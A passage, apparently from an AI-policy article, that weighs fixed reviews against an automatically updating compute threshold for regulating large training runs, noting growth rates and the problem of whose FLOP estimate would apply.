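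A plain count with regular reviews therefore looks like the better choice for the Act. Erben and colleagues suggest two reviews a year. At 5× a year, the largest training runs grow about 2.2× in six months, so each review would have to set the threshold based on the runs expected by the next review.

They also describe a threshold that would update automatically, for example by staying at a tenth of the largest known training run. With GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, that threshold would now be just under 10²⁶, close to the figure they proposed in 2025. But OpenAI hasn't published Astra's total, and a new estimate half as large would immediately halve the legal threshold. Erben and colleagues suggest that following the growth trend of many models would be more robust. Either way, the law would need to specify whose estimate applied and on what date, or a revision could put a developer's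 model from last year over the threshold.
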